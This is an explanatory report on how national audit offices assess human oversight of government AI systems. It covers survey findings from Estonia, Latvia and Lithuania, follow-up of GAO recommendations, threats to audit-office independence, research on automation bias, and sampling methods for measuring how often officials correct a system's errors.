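### What the 92 questions ask about officials

Three of the questions concern a country's place in international AI rankings. No question covers whether officials review a system's output before it takes effect, how often they change it, or which decisions a computer makes alone.

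A few questions come close to asking about human oversight, and a government could mention it in reply. These questions cover how the government deals with ethical risks such as bias, the main legal challenges, the principles in a country's AI rules, and security risks and ways to reduce them. Of the six countries that described how they handle ethical risks, one named explicit human oversight of decisions made with AI. Two of seven mentioned human oversight or responsible use as a way to reduce security risks. Three of eight raised transparency, explanation or human oversight as a legal challenge.

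Nobody asked the other countries whether officials check AI output, so these low numbers do not show that such checks are rare there. A country whose caseworkers read every file might have answered the question on ethical risks by describing its data quality rules instead.

The audit's questions follow from its purpose, which EUROSAI's project page describes as examining how prepared governments are to adopt AI. An auditor can assess preparedness from plans, budgets and staffing, without looking at individual cases. The European catalogue of audit questions covers how particular models work in more detail, but none of the five offices that first wrote it took part in the twelve-country audit.

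One of those five, Norway's, did address the group in December 2024, when Carolin Prabhu presented its performance audit of AI in central government. That audit examined the use of AI, while the twelve offices were mainly studying readiness for it. By that December they had been working from their fixed list of questions for about five months.

### Human checks in Estonia

Estonia's auditors sent a questionnaire to 58 public bodies and received 48 replies. Twenty bodies had created AI systems, but fewer than 30 systems were in active use. The auditors also interviewed officials at ministries and agencies, including the tax board.

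The audit offices asked organisations how they make sure that the systems they create are correct. Eighteen said they collected feedback from users and 17 said a person checked the results, but only six used independent testing and four held regular audits. Many organisations therefore probably relied more on human checking than on formal tests.

The answer doesn't show whether an employee read each result before acting on it or only reviewed some of them, for example 50 of last month's results, after the people affected had received their decisions. The auditors concluded that organisations mostly checked quality after the fact.

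The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund's OTT system summarises a client's situation, predicts how likely the person is to find work within six months and to lose a job again, and shows which factors matter most. The auditors list OTT as decision support but do not describe what counsellors do with the forecast, which a closer audit would examine.

Suppose OTT gives a laid-off welder a 20% chance of finding work within six months. The counsellor might offer her a training course because she needs more help, or might spend the time on clients with better prospects. An override rate would not capture the forecast's influence on that choice, because the forecast contains no recommendation for the counsellor to accept or reject. An auditor could ask counsellors to plan support for some clients with the forecast hidden, and compare those plans with the ones they make when they can see it.

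Estonia's survey also found that officials at 41 of the 48 bodies used ready-made foreign AI tools, most often ChatGPT. Thirty-three bodies had no internal procedures for using such tools correctly and securely. The auditors were mainly worried about data leaks, but without a procedure, a manager also may not know whether an official wrote the reasons for a decision or pasted them from a chatbot.

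### Latvia and Lithuania

The Latvian office published a factual review without recommendations. It invited 119 state institutions to answer a survey, and 83 did. About 17% were actively using AI and another 22% planned to, while 55% had no clear plan. Seven institutions, or 41% of those using AI, said it had raised productivity, and eight had not yet evaluated this.

The Latvian auditors thought the main challenge for institutions that already use AI was to keep enough control over the results. Among respondents, 69% had no guidelines on using AI and 40% had no risk management that covered it, though some of these institutions did not use AI and had less need of either. Among those that used AI or planned to, 62% had assessed the risk of bias and other ethical problems or planned to do so.

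Lithuania's auditors surveyed 163 public bodies and collected further information from the 22 that were running AI projects. Eighteen of the 22 did not identify and assess the risks of AI in their projects, and none had carried out an impact assessment. Nine had not appointed anyone to be responsible for their projects. Only one had a defined process for recording where its data came from.

These figures describe the conditions for a human check, not the check itself. A caseworker is more likely to notice a wrong score if someone has explained what data the system uses and where it tends to fail. Of the staff working on the Lithuanian projects, 31% had never received AI training, and only half rated their skills at eight points or higher. The officials who later receive the systems' output may know even less about AI. The auditors recommended practical guidance, better access to training,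 and rules requiring public bodies to consider AI in their cybersecurity risk assessments.

### When auditors want more AI

Several national teams criticised their governments for adopting AI too slowly. Israel's November 2024 report found that the government had no long-term national strategy and had committed only 40% of the 550 million shekels approved for the first phase of its AI programme (2021 to 2023). The share for high-performance computing was 11%. The auditors also noted that Israel had fallen from 20th to 30th place in an index of governments' readiness for AI. They wrote that people must remain central to decision-making, but they were auditing the national programme and did not test this in any ministry. Ynetnews' *Government indifference, exposed databases* reports that Israel still had no binding long-term plan with its own budget when the Comptroller presented the twelve-country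 results. The Jerusalem Post reports that Englman called the contrast with the country's strong technology industry an "innovation paradox".

North Macedonia's auditors concluded that the public sector was not ready to use AI. Between 2018 and 2023, a state innovation fund supported 48 projects with AI elements at a cost of €6.1 million, but none had led to a system in the public sector. The government's first AI assistant, which answered questions about investing in the country, cost €150,000 and later stopped working, partly because nobody renewed the supplier's contract. The auditors also described a pilot in which AI analyses emergency calls as they happen and recommends what to do. They warned that such projects need a data protection assessment, which public bodies did not yet carry out systematically. In February 2026 parliament held a public hearing on the report, according to the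 State Audit Office of North Macedonia (2026).

Swiss auditors came closest to examining whether officials or AI make decisions. The federal administration had started more than 100 AI sub-projects, but the auditors found that projects to automate decisions, or to help officials prepare them, were "vastly underrepresented". They wanted a few visible projects, including some in sensitive areas, to show how the administration can use AI responsibly.

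That recommendation is sensible because repetitive administrative work takes up officials' time and a well-run pilot can reveal problems early. But an office that encourages automation also needs to know how officials worked before it was introduced. If the Swiss administration recorded how long caseworkers now spend on a file and how often they disagree with a first draft or a colleague's proposal, auditors could later compare those figures with figures for the same work done with AI.

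## What happens after the report is published

A government can agree with an audit and change nothing. Most audit offices can demand an agency's records and publish what they find, but they cannot order the agency to switch off a model or give caseworkers more time for each file. This limit makes sense because auditors who ordered changes would later have to judge the results of their own orders. An audit of AI therefore has an effect only if managers, ministers or members of parliament act on it.

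### Replies, hearings and follow-up

US law requires the head of an agency to tell Congress and GAO in writing, within 180 days of a GAO report, what the agency has done about the report's recommendations. Agencies' yearly budget requests must also list any recommendations they have not carried out. GAO shows each recommendation on its website as open or closed, and it asks for evidence before marking one as implemented. Every year it writes to the heads of the main agencies about priority recommendations, the ones it considers most urgent. If an agency will not act, or has no legal power to, GAO can suggest that Congress consider changing the law.

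In the UK, the Public Accounts Committee cannot hold a hearing on every National Audit Office (NAO) report, so it selects some, questions the department's top official in public and makes recommendations. The government normally replies within two months in a Treasury minute, which states whether it accepts each recommendation and when it expects to finish the work. The Treasury later publishes progress reports, and the NAO keeps an online tracker. A hearing puts more pressure on a department than a written reply because officials have to answer follow-up questions, and the committee can call them back. The benefits department agreed to publish its analysis of bias after the committee criticised it.

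The Netherlands Court of Audit prints the minister's reply in its report, followed by its own response. Members of parliament can then send the minister written questions, as they did after the 2024 study of AI. The court also returns to earlier problems in its yearly audits of ministries.

Australia's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit must examine every report the Auditor-General presents to parliament, but it holds full inquiries into only some. Agencies' own audit committees track recommendations, and the Australian National Audit Office sometimes audits whether agencies carried out earlier ones. These audits are better evidence than an agency's progress reports, because managers may record a task as complete when they have only written a policy.

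A formal reply can also end the process, as it did after the Swedish audit of automated decisions.

### Audit courts that can penalise officials

France's Cour des comptes can fine the people who manage public money. It can normally do so only for a serious breach of the financial rules that caused significant financial damage, and the fine cannot exceed six months of the person's pay. Ministers are exempt. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts has wider powers. It can set binding deadlines for an agency to comply with the law, suspend some unlawful acts, fine officials, and bar them from positions of trust for up to eight years.

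Neither body appears to have penalised anyone over an AI system. The French rules would make this difficult in many cases, because they protect public money. A manager who ignored the rules might be fined if a model wrongly paid out €50 million. A fine would be harder to impose if the model wrongly refused €50 million in benefits, because the state would save money until the claimants appealed.

The court would also need to identify the person at fault. At the Swedish Tax Agency, only the director-general was formally responsible for about six million automated decisions a year, and it would be hard to show that one person had seriously mishandled any of them. Personal fines might encourage managers to test systems and keep better records. They might also lead an agency to have a junior official sign each decision without exercising any judgement, so that the official is blamed instead of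 a manager.

Regulators have penalised public bodies over their use of algorithms. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data in childcare benefits, including in the risk model. The fine was paid by one part of the state to another, and no official had to pay any of it personally.

### What "agreed" and "implemented" mean

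Audit offices often report how many of their recommendations succeed, but they define success differently. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in September 2023 that 71% of its recommendations lead to action by a minister or state secretary. This is a low threshold, since ordering a review counts as action. GAO measures the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented after four years, which has typically been about three-quarters. GAO's staff decide whether an agency has done enough, so its measure is stricter than the Dutch one, and the two figures can't be used to rank the countries.

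Both rates cover recommendations on every subject, so neither shows how agencies respond to audits of AI in particular. They also give a trivial recommendation the same weight as a difficult one. Reports without recommendations don't count towards either rate, so the Dutch study of 433 AI systems could not have affected the court's rate.

Suppose auditors find that caseworkers accept a risk model's recommendation in 99% of cases, and recommend training them to question it. The agency agrees. A year later all 400 caseworkers have taken a half-day course, and the auditors mark their recommendation as implemented. If the caseworkers still have three minutes for each file, they may keep accepting 99% of the model's recommendations. To find out, the auditors would have to measure the acceptance rate again and check a sample of cases, which takes far more work than confirming that the course took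 place.

The British benefits department published its analysis of bias, as it had agreed to do. This let outsiders see the disparity in referrals of older claimants, but publication did not by itself reduce the disparity.

### The 35 recommendations of December 2023

GAO's first government-wide review of AI inventories found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies and led to 35 recommendations. In April 2026, GAO's public record listed four of them as implemented and 31 as open.

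| What GAO recommended | Total | Implemented | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the agency's AI inventory | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Plan to bring each AI use into line with Executive Order 13960, or retire it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Government-wide guidance, staffing and coordination | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Review the agency's powers to regulate AI and send OMB a plan | 4 | 1 | 3 |

GAO's record probably understates what agencies have done, because none of its status notes is later than August 2024. Many agencies had promised to finish between September 2024 and January 2025, and GAO had not recorded whether they did. Several have since published new inventories. But in 2026 GAO still found problems in about half the inventory entries kept by the IRS. The IRS is part of the Treasury, one of the 15 agencies that GAO had told to correct their inventories.

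According to the notes, recommendations stayed open for several reasons. Some agencies did only part of the work. OMB issued most of the guidance that the law required but not a template for agencies' plans, and the government's personnel office estimated the number of AI jobs but did not create or update a job category for them. Other agencies submitted work that failed GAO's check. The inventories from Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs still had gaps, and the Department of Transportation had followed the previous year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. The Department of Health and Human Services agreed with both recommendations it received but had sent no update by July 2024.

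A recommendation can still count as implemented after the action that satisfied it is reversed, as one of the four successes shows. GAO had asked OMB for a public timetable of its AI policy work. In July 2024 GAO closed the recommendation because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 listed actions and deadlines for OMB. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. At least one open recommendation, that the US Agency for International Development correct its inventory, has also lost its purpose because the administration has since dismantled the agency.

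The ten recommendations about Executive Order 13960 come closest to addressing who decides, because the order tells agencies to clearly define people's roles in using AI. All ten were still open. However, an agency could satisfy GAO with a plan before any official changed how they worked.

### The Defense Department in October 2026

GAO's review of military AI, published on 14 October 2026, shows how the office responds when earlier recommendations stall. The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and in 2022 it set out 64 tasks for putting them into practice, an effort it named Responsible AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of these tasks were unfinished in April 2026.

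The department leaves most of this work to its parts, such as the armed services, so they need a way to share solutions. A council for that purpose did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a set of tools for generative AI. EconoTimes reports that officials from four parts of the department described problems during those months that working together could have eased. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

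GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. Four respondents said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for Responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use. The ten uses cannot represent the 378 that the department had counted by February, which its officials thought was an undercount. The answers also describe oversight arrangements and do not show how carefully operators check the targets a system picks out.

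GAO made two new recommendations, that the department give the council a charter and that it deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. But its officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation, so agreeing to the staffing recommendation may not lead to any hiring.

GAO then recommended that Congress consider directing the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar problems. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), these covered collaboration and the AI workforce and were still open in May 2026. Some date from 2022, when GAO made seven recommendations about the department's AI strategy, inventory and cooperation, and the department agreed to all of them. The department has since acted on at least one by setting up a yearly check on whether its AI strategy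 needs updating.

In December 2023, GAO recommended that the department define which staff count as its AI workforce and set a timeline for the remaining steps. The department partly agreed with the recommendation to set a timeline. In August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it would need more money to finish. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. Without a definition of its AI workforce, the department cannot easily tell how many people it has who could supervise an AI system, or how many more it needs.

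Congress can ignore GAO's suggestion too, but the defence authorisation act it passes every year gives it an obvious way to act. This review began with a request in a Senate report on the bill for 2025. Meanwhile, the administration has given more priority to speed. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force and for Responsible AI to use models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications.

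### What makes an audit office independent

An audit office that cannot give orders relies on people believing its findings, and they have less reason to believe them if the government controls the office. Three safeguards matter most. The first is limits on ministers' power to appoint and dismiss the head of the office, because a minister who can choose an ally or remove a critic can influence what the office examines. The second is a secure budget, so that the government cannot cut the office's funding in response to a critical report. The third is a legal right to see records, which for AI should cover test results and logs of what officials did with a system's output.

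These safeguards are weakening in many countries. OECD/IDI cite a worldwide survey of audit offices, published in 2023, which found that their independence had declined for the third time in a row. Many offices reported limits on control over their own budgets, restricted access to information, and interference. Between 2018 and 2025, a mechanism for responding to threats against audit offices handled 18 cases.

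According to OECD/IDI, an audit office's independence depends on habits, relationships and trust as well as good laws. Of the main factors that the consulted audit offices named as strengthening their independence, 58% were informal. This figure reflects the offices' own opinions, and they have an interest in the subject. GAO, for example, helped with the study's surveys and country visits. The study also claims that attempts to weaken an audit office often begin with attacks on its credibility, but outsiders can check that claim against events.

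### GAO's leadership, budget and access to records

GAO, the US audit office, has strong legal protection, but all three safeguards have been in dispute since 2025. The conflict is mainly about money rather than AI. GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke a 1974 budget law by withholding funds that Congress had approved. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports that GAO reached the same conclusion in September 2026 about the president's plan to cancel $810 million. Russell Vought, the head of OMB, called GAO "hyper partisan" in response. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports the administration's argument that GAO has no authority over it because GAO belongs to the legislative branch.

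GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025. Dodaro chose Orice Williams Brown, a senior GAO official, as acting Comptroller General, and she has all the powers of the post until the Senate confirms a successor. Under a 1980 law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president. Krawzak (2026), in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*, explains that the commission has sometimes failed to agree and each party then sent its own list, but the commission had always met and interviewed candidates.

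The commission did not meet in 2026. On 16 November President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at OMB. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible, said Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and could have submitted names. His committee approved Ueland 8–7 along party lines on 1 December, and the full Senate has yet to vote. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (2026) reports that Republicans hope to confirm him before Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, has kept the nomination out of a group vote on nominees, so senators would have to consider it separately.

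Ueland told senators that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party sees the office's leader as partisan, its members can dismiss even the strongest evidence. The nomination also complicates audits of AI. OMB writes the rules on how federal agencies use AI and report it, and has yet to complete one of GAO's 35 recommendations. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he could spend up to 15 years directing audits of rules that his former office wrote. He could not simply drop the subject, though, because Congress requests much of GAO's work.

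Paul accepted that GAO is objective and does good work, but said waste and fraud had grown under its last head because Congress did not act on its recommendations. If he is right, a more independent GAO would still change little unless Congress is willing to use its findings.

GAO's budget for 2027 is also undecided. In May the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut it by 25%, to about $610 million. Senate Republicans proposed $860 million in November, an increase of nearly 6% (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The House cut would make it harder for GAO to hire the data scientists it needs to test AI systems. Unlike the Senate draft, the House bill would also stop the Comptroller General from suing over withheld funds unless Congress specifically authorised it. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and Congress may extend it instead of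 agreeing on a budget.

Agencies have already withheld records from auditors in one large audit. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to modernise federal technology, and ordered agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examined whether agencies had protected those systems and the personal data in them. Without the withheld records, auditors could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access at the six agencies they reviewed, or whether its staff followed security rules. Two of the six challenged GAO's authority to investigate at all, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

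An agency that refuses to give auditors records of who accessed its systems could also refuse to show how often its officials reject a model's recommendations. US law allows the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to sue for records. GAO first sued in 2002, seeking information about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General lacked standing. In 2017, Congress strengthened the right to sue. The Comptroller General decides whether to use that right, so whoever the Senate confirms will determine how hard GAO presses agencies that withhold records.

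## Can an audit show whether officials still decide?

National audit offices have examined how many AI systems government agencies list, what rules agencies have for human oversight, and how many decisions computers make alone. An agency could do well on all three while its officials approve almost everything a system recommends. Auditors could check for this by taking a random sample of cases, working out where the system was wrong, and counting how often an official corrected it. None of the audits in the US, the UK, the Netherlands, Sweden, Australia or the twelve-country group reports such a test.

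### What the audits measured

Lists of systems, such as the US inventories, help auditors decide where to look but reveal little about officials.

Checks on rules and procedures give more evidence of whether officials still decide. For example, the Australian tax office lacked staff training materials for most of its recent models, which is a reason to doubt that officers understand the scores. But a manual that allows caseworkers to disagree with a system does not show that they ever do.

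Sweden's count of automated decisions identifies cases that no official judged. It does not show how carefully officials handled the rest.

The Dutch study of pandemic aid and the Australian audit of models for work expense claims came closer to observing officials at work. Neither established whether officials were right when they agreed with the system.

### How people use a system's advice

Many laws rely on officials to catch a system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that most of the evidence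 shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies may therefore create "a false sense of security", because an agency can adopt a poor system and blame the official who failed to correct it.

Police officers in London who checked the matches suggested by a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. But Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Oversight can work, so an auditor has to find out whether it does in the office being audited.

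The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes further cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, a Polish algorithm sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they received. Counsellors could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's robodebt scheme, many employees processed debt notices without proper review, partly because they had targets for the number of notices.

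These officials had reasons, largely unrelated to trust in computers, to agree with the system. Experiments can separate such pressures from automation bias. The EDPS describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and people who viewed AI favourably also corrected fewer. Benefits software could have the same effect on caseworkers if it requires a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

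Other experiments found much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the US public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Three other experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, found no evidence of automation bias. Rates from experiments like these do not transfer easily to a benefits office, where a caseworker may see the same system's output thousands of times.

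Officials may become less alert to a system's mistakes as they use it repeatedly. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. That reliance made people less able to notice even obvious mistakes the system made later. The article gives no figures, but if the effect is large, an auditor who tests officials in a system's first month could find them more alert than they will be a year later.

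Officials also reject sound advice. According to Green, judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. Judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. These judges were deciding for themselves, but they added their own bias.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also described by the EDPS, tested whether professionals correct discrimination. The 1,400 participants made hiring or lending decisions, some with AI recommendations and some without. Researchers had designed one of the two AI systems to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An official who disagrees with a system may therefore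 be following the employer's wishes.

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) says researchers do not yet know which kind of oversight works best for public benefits. It advises agencies to give reviewers the time and support to overturn AI decisions, and to monitor whether the oversight works. An agency that follows this advice would produce much of the evidence an auditor needs.

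### What would show an official's influence

Auditors could use five kinds of evidence, which differ greatly in cost.

| Evidence | Main cost | Closest use in the national audits |
|---|---|---|
| Case logs | Low if the software already keeps them | Sweden used agencies' case data to count decisions that no official handled |
| Time per case | Low once logs exist | None (Sweden measured how long applicants waited) |
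| Override rate | Low once logs exist | Australia reported how often officers adjusted a claim the model had selected |
| Re-examination of sampled cases | Many hours of experienced reviewers' time | None for recommendations (British auditors use the benefits department's own samples to assess wrong payments) |
| Trial with and without the recommendation | Months of planning, and officials' time away from live cases | None |

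A good case log records what the system recommended, which documents the official opened, what the official decided and when. It can prove that an official refused a disability claim without looking at the medical report, but not that an official who opened the report read it.

The same log shows how long each case took. If a caseworker approved 60 refusals in ten minutes, auditors can tell without an interview that the caseworker did not study the files. Longer times are harder to interpret because a file may stay open while the caseworker answers the phone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026), a proposal for adapting US administrative law to AI, recommends random audits to find officials who approve recommendations too fast to have checked them.

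Override rates show whether officials ever disagree with the system. Caputo would monitor each official's rate and treat an official who never overrides the system, or who seems to do so at random, as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. But a low rate is ambiguous. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and an external audit cited by the EDPS found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, which could mean that they trusted it too much or that it was usually right.

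To tell these apart, someone has to judge the cases again. Experienced reviewers would take a random sample and decide each case from the original file, without seeing the system's recommendation or the official's decision, since either could influence them. Comparing the three answers shows how often the system was wrong and how often the official corrected it. Britain's benefits department, for example, already re-examines samples of claims every year to estimate how much it overpays. It could also record what any system had recommended in each sampled case.

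Only a trial, not re-examination, can show what an official would have decided without the recommendation. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases that analysts completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The managers' judgement evidently helped, which the agency could not have learned from a description of their role. The trial tested how managers assign work, but an auditor could use the same design to test how caseworkers decide claims.

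### An invented example with 400 cases

Suppose a benefits agency uses a system that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim, and officials change 2% of its recommendations. The figures in this example are invented.

The 2% override rate could describe either of two agencies. In one, the system is wrong in two cases out of every 100 and officials correct both. In the other, the system is wrong in 20 cases out of every 100 and officials correct only two, so 18 people get the wrong decision.

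Auditors therefore re-examine 400 random cases and find that the system's recommendation was wrong in 24 of them, or 6%. Officials had corrected six of the 24, a correction rate of 25%. They had changed eight recommendations in all, so the other two changes replaced sound recommendations with wrong decisions.

| | System was right | System was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official followed the recommendation | 374 | 18 | 392 |
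| Official changed the recommendation | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 376 | 24 | 400 |

The officials corrected one in four of the 24 errors and missed the rest. They were not changing recommendations at random, because that would have corrected only about 2% of the errors, or less than one. Overall, their review reduced the number of wrong decisions from 24 to 20.

The 25% is uncertain because it rests on only 24 cases. Statisticians express this with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. With *p* for the observed rate (0.25), *n* for the number of wrong recommendations (24) and *z* = 1.96, one standard method, Wilson's, gives the limits as

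[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This puts the share of errors that officials correct between about 12% and 45%. If 3,000 of the agency's 50,000 recommendations a year are wrong, officials might be correcting as few as 360 or as many as 1,350. The auditors can say with some confidence that officials miss more than half of the errors, but they can't say much else.

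A larger sample narrows the range. The next table assumes that the auditors keep finding errors and corrections at the same rates, and that each case takes a reviewer 30 minutes.

| Cases re-examined | Wrong recommendations | Corrected by officials | 95% interval | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24 | 6 | 12% to 45% | 200 hours |
| 1,600 | 96 | 24 | 17% to 35% | 800 hours |
| 4,000 | 240 | 60 | 20% to 31% | 2,000 hours |

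Reviewing four times as many cases makes the range about half as wide. The largest sample would take one reviewer more than a year. The reviewer would spend most of that time on cases where the system was right, which can't show whether officials catch errors.

Auditors could save time by planting errors. Airports already test security screeners this way. The EDPS describes software that adds images of fictional threats to luggage X-rays at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could insert 96 made-up claims with wrong recommendations among the real ones. It would learn about as much about how often its officials correct wrong recommendations as it would by re-examining 1,600 real cases. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real mistakes, and the agency would need to stop any resulting payment or letter before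 it went out.

These intervals also assume that the reviewers are right and that the cases are independent of one another, and either assumption could be wrong. Two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether someone with a back injury can work, so a third may have to settle some cases. If the same two officials handled most of the 24 errors, the sample is better evidence about those two than about the office, and the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest.

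### Whether this is an auditor's business

Most auditors are not allowed to question the merits of policy, so an auditor who criticised a department for handing decisions to a computer might exceed the audit office's mandate.

Auditors can still check whether officials' review works as a safeguard if the law requires it or the department has described it to parliament. The review also costs money. In the invented example, if each review took ten minutes, officials would spend about 67 hours reviewing 400 cases. This would reduce wrong decisions by four, at nearly 17 hours for each. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the agency should give officials more time, improve the system, or use the hours for something else.

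New legislation could clarify the auditor's role. Caputo proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the record that a court examines when someone challenges a decision. It would describe the system's purpose, data, tests, monitoring and changes. It would also state whether people review all, some or none of the outputs, what discretion reviewers have, and whether they "empirically use their discretion". To show whether they do, an agency would need evidence such as how often reviewers correct the system's outputs.

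Under Caputo's proposal, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency documented and tested the system and an independent check confirmed that it met the audit standards. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". GAO and the agencies' inspectors general could act as outside auditors, though they would need more technical capacity. People could still challenge a decision by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed.

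This would give agencies a strong reason to measure what their officials do. It would also make a superficial audit more harmful, because an agency that passed one would be harder to challenge in court. Green would require agencies to publish evidence before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions. The evidence would have to show that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions, and an agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case for it. But a test before adoption cannot fully show how officials will behave after a year of use. An agency could combine the two approaches by running a trial before adoption and re-examining cases afterwards.

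### A gradual shift across the state

Auditing one system at a time may miss a change that happens in many places at once. Suppose a benefits office first uses a model to decide which claims are urgent, then adds software that summarises files, and later a tool that drafts refusal letters. Each system might pass its own audit, yet after five years the caseworkers may decide much less. If the tax office, the immigration service and the courts do the same, no single audit will show the combined result. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns about this kind of erosion.

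Repeated measurement can partly show whether officials still decide. In Sweden, figures from several years showed that the automated share of parental benefit decisions had doubled. An audit office could choose perhaps 20 important services and publish the same measures for each of them every year, including the share of automated decisions, the time officials spend on a case and the correction rate. It would have to follow the whole service from application to decision, because a measure tied to one piece of software ends when the agency replaces that software.

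Caputo would also require an agency to give notice when an update to a model significantly changes its results, its reasoning or its effect on particular groups. A series of small updates could add up to a significant change without triggering this notice, unless the agency compared each new version with the original as well as the previous one.

Auditors could not examine every government use of AI, so they would have to choose among them. Caputo notes that US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the 2025 inventory, including 445 that they classed as high-impact. Re-examining 400 cases for each of the 445 would mean reading 178,000 files, or about 89,000 hours of work at half an hour each. The actual total would be lower because some of these uses do not involve individual cases.

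Auditors also need a reliable list of AI systems to choose from. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, which the government published in November 2025, for what they revealed about each system, the procedures around it and the discretion of the people who use it. The entries came from 42 of the Canadian government's more than 200 organisations. They commonly described technical capabilities and gains in efficiency, but rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's output.

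One register entry covers Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry contains almost no information about how officers review the system's flags, so a reader cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically leads to a check. The register does not list Chinook, at least under that name, although the immigration department has used it to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits.

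The gaps Das and colleagues found show that an auditor who relied on the register would miss a system that matters to many applicants. They do not show that border officers lack training or follow the flags blindly, because the researchers examined the register and did not observe any officials. To find such systems, auditors could take a sample of decisions and trace which software handled each case. This method does not depend on the agency having recognised a tool as AI.

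### Drafts and summaries

Case logs are less useful when a language model shapes an official's thinking without recommending anything. About 86% of the systems in the Canadian register are for government employees, and many of these systems search, summarise or draft. One highlights "essential details" in applications from employers who want to hire temporary foreign workers. Das and colleagues point out that the official then shifts from interpreting the material to verifying the system's version of it. Marsh (2026) raises the same concern about political leaders and officials who consult chatbots in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*.

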